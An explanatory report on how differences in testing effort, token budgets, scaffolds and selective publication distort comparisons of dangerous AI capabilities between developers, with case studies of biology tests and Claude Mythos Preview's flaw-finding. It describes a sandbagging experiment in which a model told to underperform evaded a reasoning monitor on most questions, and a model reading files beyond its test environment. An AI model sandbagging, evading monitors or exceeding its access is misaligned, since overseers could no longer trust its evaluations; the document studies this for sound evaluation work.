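# Unequal testing effort and the comparison of dangerous AI capabilities across developers

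## What does a reported dangerous capability measure?

Developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, test those models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Developers publish many of their results. A finding is a published report of a dangerous capability, a harmful behaviour or a safeguard failure. Journalists, customers and regulators use these findings to compare different companies' models.

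That comparison is flawed because developers differ in how much they publish and in search effort, which is the people, expert hours, computing power, attempts and time they use to look for problems. If two companies had exactly the same model, the one that looked harder and published more would seem to have the more dangerous one. Statisticians call this kind of factor a confound. It differs between the things being compared and affects the result, so an observer can mistake it for the cause being studied.

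### Tests and system cards

Testers cannot have someone build a bioweapon to check whether a model helps, so they substitute a safer task that calls on similar skills. One common substitute is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. An answer with any wrong pick scores zero. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

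A score like that depends on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The most obvious obstacle is refusal. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a refusal is normally scored the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI corrected for this by counting every refusal as a right answer, which raised Astra's score to 63.11%, a deliberately high estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that staff instead ran several biology tests on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure ability rather than willingness to help, although even this version occasionally refused.

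Both of these documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests, risks and safeguards. The company that sells the model writes the card and has wide latitude over which tests to run and how to describe them. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

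### What success and failure prove

If a model completes a task, it can do the task, so a success sets a lower bound on the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of telling whether they got the best out of the model. A different prompt, better tools or extra training might have turned the failure into a success. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluator METR in which changes in elicitation affected results more than changes of model version did on some tasks.

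Developers accept the argument; OpenAI, for example, calls its own evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international conference, also treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment of Astra shows the difference between positive and negative results. Under one of the two conditions that OpenAI set in advance, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities, which is neither a positive result nor a negative one. Astra then produced a positive result when it found several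 flaws in a hardened operating system and chained them together to get from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. Results of this kind led OpenAI to conclude that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A failed search for flaws could have made that conclusion less likely, but it could not have ruled out the capability.

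A positive result is evidence of a capability only if it was graded correctly, though. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran 225 automated attacks against each of two models and used a language model to judge which had worked. The judge scored 40% of the attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read all of those responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate was 60.9% according to the judge and 45.8% according to the human reader. The check relied on one reader with a strict standard, and two other automated graders put Claude's rate at 4.9% and 11.6%. Still, the judge's error was much larger for Claude than for GPT-4o, so its raw success rates were useless for comparing the two models.

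*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

### From a problem to a published finding

Before the public hears of a problem in a model, the problem has to exist, the testers have to find it, and the developer has to publish it. For a problem that does exist, a short formula covers the rest:

P(published) = r × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

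Here p is the chance that one probe, such as a single prompt or one run of a task, reveals the problem. The number of probes is n, and r is the chance that the developer publishes a problem it has found. If the probes are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this detection probability by r gives the chance that the developer publishes the finding.

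Suppose two developers have identical models, each with 100 separate problems that each show up once in 1,000 probes, and both developers publish everything they find. The first makes 200 probes, which gives it about an 18% chance of finding any given problem, so it will report about 18 of them. The second makes 3,000 probes, which raises the chance to about 95%, so it will report about 95. Even if the first developer's model had 300 such problems, it would report only about 54 and would still look like the safer company.

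The size of the distortion depends on how rare the problem is. Both developers would almost certainly catch a problem that shows up once in 20 probes. If it shows up once in a million, their chances of catching it are 0.02% and 0.3%, a ratio close to 15 to 1, which is the ratio of their probe counts. Unequal effort therefore mainly distorts comparisons of rare faults, which can matter a lot once a model has millions of users.

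Selective publication can widen the difference or reverse it. If the developer that ran 200 probes publishes half of what it finds and the more thorough developer publishes everything, their chances of having a published finding are 9% and 95%. If instead the thorough developer publishes one finding in ten and the other publishes everything, the thorough developer's chance is 9.5% and the other's is 18%, even though the thorough developer ran fifteen times as many probes. The chances are equal when the thorough developer publishes about 19% of what it finds and the other publishes everything.

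Nobody outside a company knows its r, but it seems to vary between companies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, OpenAI said, it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card describes a case where an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency; another company might have left it out. r can also change within one company. Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour beyond its system cards, which could raise its count of findings even if its models stayed the same.

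The formula also shows how much a negative result should change an observer's estimate. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the one-in-1,000 problem is equally likely to exist or not. After 200 probes that turn up nothing, the observer should still put the chance that it exists at about 45%. After 3,000, the chance drops to about 5%. A reader who does not know n therefore cannot tell how strongly a report of "we found nothing" counts against the problem's existence.

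In practice, p depends partly on the tester. A skilled specialist with good tools has a better chance per attempt than a novice, so a count of probes understates the differences in effort. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general version of the formula, 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), in which each query i has its own probability of producing the bad output. It finds that the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. A thousand near-copies of a weak prompt may therefore be less likely to produce the bad output than fifty different prompts. The paper also notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so users may encounter what every developer's testers missed.

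### Which results suffer most

Scores on a shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every developer runs, are the least affected by unequal testing effort. Everyone uses the same number of questions, and the result is a share of that number rather than a count of what testers happened to find. Elicitation still affects the scores, and can change which of two closely matched models ranks first. On the SecureBio questions, Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra before correcting for refusals and 63.11% after, so the treatment of refusals determines which model scores higher. Anthropic also found that an update to its own testing software reversed the order of two older Claude models, whose scores changed from 0.59 and 0.56 to 0.55 and 0.59. The company does not regard gaps of that size as meaningful, and readers should not either. *The 2026 Singapore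 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that reports document the elicitation procedure, the test environment and the criteria for success, which would at least make such differences visible.

Differences in testing effort affect open-ended searches more than tests with a fixed list of questions. In an open-ended search, experts or automated attackers look for anything dangerous, with no natural stopping point, so the developer determines both p and n. The results can also depend heavily on who does the searching. When chemistry experts probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two of them judged its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer that had hired only the third would have had little to report. Anthropic also says that it may skip some of its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the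 frontier, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. That is a reasonable way to spend money, but it means that the absence of a reported capability for such a model may be because Anthropic did not run the study.

Incident counts are the measure most affected by how hard a company looks. An incident is a harmful or unauthorised action that a model took in testing or in use. The total depends on how heavily people use the model, how much of its activity the company monitors, whether anyone reviews old transcripts (records of past runs), and what the company counts as an incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but a company that kept no transcripts and did no monitoring would have had none to investigate.

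Dividing the number of incidents by a known number of tasks makes models easier to compare. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models on the same tasks is far more informative than comparing raw incident totals, but the result would not be comparable with that of another developer using different tasks and a different monitor. Statistical corrections can partly address this problem, provided developers disclose enough about their searches.

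### The human misuser and the model acting alone

How thoroughly testers need to search for a dangerous capability depends on whose behaviour the test is meant to bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between establishing an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model and establishing one on what the model might do when something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour.

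When the adversary is human, the testers stand in for the attacker, so they need to be at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all likely lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. If such a team searches thoroughly and finds nothing, that is real evidence of safety against lone-wolf terrorists. It is much weaker evidence of safety against a state's intelligence service, and Barnett and Thiergart add that if the model's weights leak, attackers are in nearly the same position as the testers. Developers do not always compare their testers with likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 50% on this criterion because the policy listed elicitation methods without relating them to the effort likely attackers would make.

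The second aim has no such yardstick. It depends partly on propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current methods as unreliable for measuring either. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester drew out. It might also deliberately underperform during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted.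 But if a model did, p would be close to zero during testing and higher in use, and 3,000 probes would find hardly more than 200 would.

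## How much do results change with the effort spent on a test?

An evaluator can measure how effort affects a result by keeping the model the same and changing only the test. Most recent experiments of this kind vary the amount of computing power. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a tester has to decide how many tokens a model may use on a task. A low limit saves money, but a model that runs out of tokens halfway to a solution scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

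### Token budgets

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from hacking tasks run with much higher limits. It allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its own private tasks, while its partner Irregular, a security company, allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models were still improving at the highest budgets, while older ones gained less. The long runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate exact success rates.

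AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a token limit of 2.5 million and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, because AISI had said in May that the longest task in the suite would take a person 12 hours. Progress among models from the past year also appeared faster at the higher limit, with a trend about 60% steeper.

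Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and real attacks on computer networks are long tasks.

In The Last Ones, a test built by AISI, a model has to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on this network and a smaller industrial one. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The person running the test needed no special skill to achieve this.

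Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million, it averaged 16 and Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model released two months later, averaged 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Using ten times as many tokens therefore raised Opus 4.6's average by about as much as switching to the stronger model did. If one developer tested with 10 million tokens and another with 100 million, the effect of the larger budget could be mistaken for a difference between model generations.

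Hacking could be a special case. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked a wider range of subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions, and added AISI's earlier hacking data. They treated a curve as flat if it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget.

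| Benchmark | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget tested | Average gain | Curves at the end of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Newer models mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mostly flat |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six rising |
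| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six flat |
| AISI hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten rising |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five rising |

The software scores hardly changed, partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on those benchmarks. AISI also cites METR results which suggest that the gains may not continue for every kind of software task. HealthBench scores didn't change with a budget 600 times larger. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results on Humanity's Last Exam very well, because models gained 12 points there without any tools. It would therefore be risky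 to assume that a larger budget wouldn't raise scores on a written test of biology knowledge.

### Attempts, tools and prompts

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The gain over the first submission alone ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9.3 points when the model got no information about its answers and 25.2 when it was told whether each one was right. A task counted as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates how useful the model would be to someone who didn't know the answer and so couldn't pick out the right one. This is less of a problem for hackers, who can usually see whether an attack worked.

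These methods were deliberately simple, and the researchers didn't train the models any further. They describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out of a model.

Results also depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and background information. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search about 150 files of a real product's code for security flaws. Each model worked first with a bare prompt and then with detailed instructions plus a map of how the functions in the code connect. They ran each setup twice and gave more points for severe flaws. The richer scaffold raised the score of Gemma, a small model, by 86%. GLM, a mid-range model, gained 36%, and Composer, a cheap but strong model, gained 20%. GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four, gained 2%,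 which is within the normal variation between runs.

In a larger comparison of 24 combinations of model and software, the same researchers confirmed 265 distinct flaws. The best combination found only 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% were each found by only one model. Repeating an identical search also helped, because a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. A team that runs one model only once will therefore miss flaws that a second run could have found.

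Two competent teams can easily get different results from the same model because they have so many choices to make. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and sets out a checklist to make the institute's own experiments more comparable. Researchers should choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and make sure no test material has leaked into what they used to develop their prompts. They should also find and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat failed work.

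AISI cites earlier research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. It also uses elicitation experiments to judge what attackers with different skills and resources could get from a model. The checklist improves the quality of an experiment, but two teams could follow it and still spend very different amounts of time and money.

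### Extra effort helps some models more than others

In the experiments, light testing understated models' abilities by different amounts, so a reader can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every score. Larger token budgets mostly favour newer models, which widens the gap between strong and weak ones. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, a better scaffold narrowed that gap, because the weaker models needed the help and GPT-5.5 mostly didn't. Gains also vary widely around the average. On FrontierMath the average gain was 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0, although the study used only 12 tasks from that benchmark.

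The same is true of searches for harmful behaviour. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, compared a fixed list of test prompts with an adaptive search, in a study of seven models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the adaptive search one model writes the prompts, another grades the responses, and the program uses the grades to decide what to try next. It sorts tests into 12 risk categories. For each category it draws a random number from the distribution

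Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

where n is the number of tests so far and f the number of failures found, and it usually picks the category with the highest draw. A category with 8 failures in 10 tests draws 0.75 on average. One with no failures in 2 tests averages only 0.25, but its draws vary so much that it still wins some of the time. The program therefore spends most of its effort on known weaknesses without giving up on the rest.

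Each search lasted 1,000 rounds, or 3,200 for models using tools. Adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate than the fixed list for every model with a baseline, but the size of the increase varied by model and capability. No single correction factor would therefore convert one developer's fixed-list results into what an adaptive search would have found.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the failure rates are not estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the program keeps going back to weak spots. Claude wrote the prompts and Gemini did the grading in all the main experiments, but other pairings uncovered different evidence in a separate experiment. The seven models in the study include both Claude and Gemini, so a different pairing might have changed how the models compared.

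Extra testing effort can reverse a ranking if it helps some models more than others. Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and gains 3 points each time the budget doubles, while model B starts at 35% and gains 5 points per doubling. These numbers are invented, but AISI did find a steady gain per doubling. With equal budgets, A leads until about 11 million tokens, and at 50 million B leads by 58% to 54%. But if A's developer tests with 50 million tokens and B's developer stops at 2 million, the published scores would be 54% and 35%. A would appear to lead by 19 points, even though B scores higher when both models get 50 million tokens.

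### The search behind Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic described a leap in the model's ability to find flaws in code and to write exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. The model's record is impressive, but much of it came from a large and well-funded search, so it is a good test of how far anyone can separate a model's ability from the effort spent on the search.

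Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's own search for vulnerabilities. The model first rated every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, with a prompt that essentially asked for a security vulnerability. They could read the code, run the program and test their ideas. Another copy checked their reports and threw out trivial ones, and human specialists validated the most serious before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

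The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues say the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight. If one run in a thousand reveals a flaw, 50 runs have about a 5% chance of finding it. This is a rough estimate, because the runs concentrated on different files and some were much more likely to succeed than others.

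Anthropic's strongest evidence for the model itself comes from tests in which an older model got a similar amount of effort.

| Test | Effort | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox flaws into exploits | Several hundred attempts | 2 exploits | 181 exploits |
| Crashing open-source programs | One run on each of about 7,000 entry points | About 250 to 275 lesser crashes, no full takeovers | 595 lesser crashes, 10 full takeovers |
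| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | Two hours per flaw | 15 exploits | 157 exploits |
| The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps |

The first two rows come from Carlini and colleagues. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, and from a second benchmark, ExploitBench. On ExploitBench, every model had the same scaffold and 300 turns. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model achieved it on any. One other model did so on 2 of the 41 when it used a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's creators checked the Claude transcripts, and a gap that large is hard to explain by a slightly better setup.

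Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about exploits. It combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that a specialised version of GPT-5.5 was just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes the confusion partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

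### Finding flaws is harder to credit to the model

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave the most widely quoted comparison. It said that work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release, and work with Mythos Preview to fixes for 271 in a later one (statement reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). The searches behind this twelvefold increase differed in more than the model. The 22 came from a two-week collaboration in February. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, Mozilla then greatly improved its methods for running models at scale, while the models also became more capable.

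The number of rare flaws found grows roughly in proportion to both the chance of success per run and the number of runs. A twelvefold increase could therefore come from a model that is twice as likely to succeed per run and a search that is six times as large, or the other way round. In the crash test in the table, both models had one run per entry point, and Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many of the lesser crashes. This suggests that a good part of Mozilla's increase came from the larger and better-organised search, although the ratio may not carry over, because crashing a program isn't the same task as finding security flaws in Firefox.

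The totals for Project Glasswing have the same problem on a larger scale, because they don't show how many flaws an older model would have found with the same money. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, and the rise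 could reflect that spending.

Sceptics argued that the model mattered less than Anthropic implied. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one critic who complained that the search conditions and the role humans played were unclear. Carlini and colleagues had already answered some of this. They wrote that almost all the flaws came from runs with no human involvement after the first prompt, and that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. But over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't publish the details for outsiders to check.

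Other companies tried to reproduce the published finds with cheaper or older models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small models the faulty function behind Mythos Preview's most prominent FreeBSD exploit, and all eight spotted the flaw. Only one of the eight worked out the whole of the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. A follow-up test weakened the result considerably. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three reported a flaw in all three runs, and only one was right every time. A model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the small models also had a great deal of help,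 including being told which code to look at.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a fairer attempt, though Vidoc also sells security tools. Vidoc gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 the right file, let each model divide it into sections, and set a separate agent to work on each section. Opus 4.6 found three of the five flaws, including the OpenBSD one, in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found two of the five and missed the OpenBSD flaw each time. Both models made only partial progress on the other two. Scanning a file cost less than $30, about the same as Anthropic's successful run on OpenBSD. Anthropic spent the rest of its $20,000 searching places that didn't contain that flaw, which isn't necessary when the search starts with the right file.

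Knowing which file contains a flaw isn't always enough to find it, however. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the right file, a fixed number of tries and tools that could only read the source code. No model found four of the target flaws, and only GPT-5.5 found two. The models often noticed something suspicious in the file without identifying the actual mistake. The researchers say the gap between these results and Anthropic's could come from the model, the prompts, the size of the campaign, the checking process or undisclosed human choices. Vidoc's agents also went through each file section by section, which may be why they did better.

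The software library curl was a harder test, because several AI tools had scanned its code before Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could have. But by the end of June curl had disclosed a further 18 flaws, six of them discovered by AISLE, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Unless most of those were in newly written code, the Mythos Preview scan had missed existing flaws, and its single find reflects how long and how well somebody searched as much as it reflects the model's ability.

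Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget is unclear. The model has more clearly improved at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it. One user told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that it finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did.

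Finding flaws with less searching is a real capability, even if a patient expert could have found the same flaws with an older model, because it lets less skilled people do the work. Since a better model needs less searching, the credit is also harder to divide between the model and the search with a single percentage. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models weren't already close to the maximum score. The most direct test would be to give Opus 4.6 the same thousand runs on the same version of OpenBSD, with the same scaffold and checks, and count the flaws it finds.

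## What do system cards show about how hard each developer looked?

Readers can't separate a model's ability from the effort spent testing it unless they know how much effort there was. System cards are the obvious place to look, but each developer chooses what to report. Biology is a good domain for comparing developers because researchers have already reviewed several developers' biology tests, and because those tests range from quick quizzes to exercises that take experts days.

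### One card in detail

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside partners took part in several of the biology tests. These partners included SecureBio, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and Frontier Design Group, which ran a planning exercise. The table shows what Anthropic disclosed in the card about the effort behind each test.

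| Test | Version of the model | People or attempts | Time and computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended probing by experts and non-experts | Earlier version, safeguards off | Size of panels not stated | Not stated |
| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Earlier version, safeguards off | Five biologists, paired with language-model experts | 16 hours |
| Two long virology tasks | Safeguards off for some scores | Not stated | Not stated |
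| SecureBio virology questions | Safeguards off for some scores | Several trials, number not stated | Not stated |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Safeguards off for some scores | 10 target pathogens | Not stated |
| RNA design | Final version | Eight attempts | Two hours of tool use, 1 million tokens, one graphics processor |
| RNA design with examples | Final version | Eight attempts | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens |
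| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Final version | One submission covering 1,000 sequences | Three levels of resources |

Anthropic's earlier system cards describe some of the older tests in more detail, so a reader could use them to fill in a few of the gaps, but would have to check whether the set-up had changed since.

The RNA task comes closest to allowing a fair comparison. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each scored for an unnamed property, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had already given the same task to 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Another developer could in principle repeat the test with the same limits and get a comparable result.

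One of the eight attempts predicted scores better than the best human participant and any earlier Claude model. A developer that made only one attempt would probably have missed that result. Anthropic compares the model with the human participants by its average score, which is sensible because more attempts usually raise the best score but don't by themselves raise the average.

It is less clear whether a million tokens was enough. In AISI's hacking experiments, performance kept improving past 50 million tokens, although biology tasks may behave differently. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in the second version of the RNA task, but Anthropic had doubled the token limit, given it twelve times as much time and supplied eight graded reports from an older model, so the result doesn't show how much the extra tokens alone helped. Anthropic doesn't mention training the model further on similar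 tasks for either the RNA test or the virology tests, though such training is one of the stronger ways to draw out an ability.

The card gives much less detail about the tests that depend on people. The open-ended probing covered the whole process of developing a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic publishes the scales on which experts rated the model's help, but not how many people took part or for how long, which would show how thorough the search was. The testers' skill also mattered, since scientists on Anthropic's staff who tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help reported that they needed their expertise to phrase questions in a way that got useful answers.

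Removing the safeguards makes a model refuse less, but it may also make the model slightly less competent. Anthropic warns that some of the flaws the human testers saw, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be worse in a version without safeguards than in the released one.

Effort can also change from one card to the next. Nine people answered Anthropic's questions after the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, released two months later, Anthropic ran two 16-hour exercises with 16 participants each, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If everyone worked the full time, that is an increase from about 144 person-hours to 512. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The teams had significant trouble with the software and tools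 around the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of this may have been unrelated to the model's ability. Better tools might have produced a higher estimate.

### How the developers compared in 2025

Differences between companies are much larger. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) reviewed the biology tests that eight companies had reported for their latest models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) examined how companies interpreted such tests. The table combines their findings for six developers.

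| Developer | Model | Biology tests reported | Benchmarks as a share of the developer's biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | About 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | About 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 multiple-choice tests; open-ended probing mentioned without results | About 80% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Testing mentioned without results | – |
| xAI | – | None found | – |
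| DeepSeek | – | None found | – |

Ho and Berg count a test as a benchmark if it consists of closed questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks take little work to run once the questions are written, whereas expert probing and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with a model's help, take a lot of skilled people's time. A high share of benchmarks therefore suggests a less labor-intensive search, although the percentage alone doesn't show how large the search was.

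The benchmarks are also the only tests that outsiders can easily compare between companies. If the percentages apply to those two cards, benchmarks made up about four of Anthropic's ten tests (40 percent) and two of OpenAI's four (half). Most of Anthropic's additional tests would then be ones that outsiders could not easily compare with OpenAI's. As Ho and Berg point out, nobody outside the companies knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial on acquiring bioweapons, even though the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability.

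Even the comparable tests were becoming less useful, because models had already scored close to the maximum on most public biology benchmarks. The SecureBio virology questions were the main exception. Ho and Berg consider a low score on these tests reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because answering questions is far from making a weapon. They also found many of the other tests too poorly described to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement with the model. That implies a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain in the system card whether scores could go that high.

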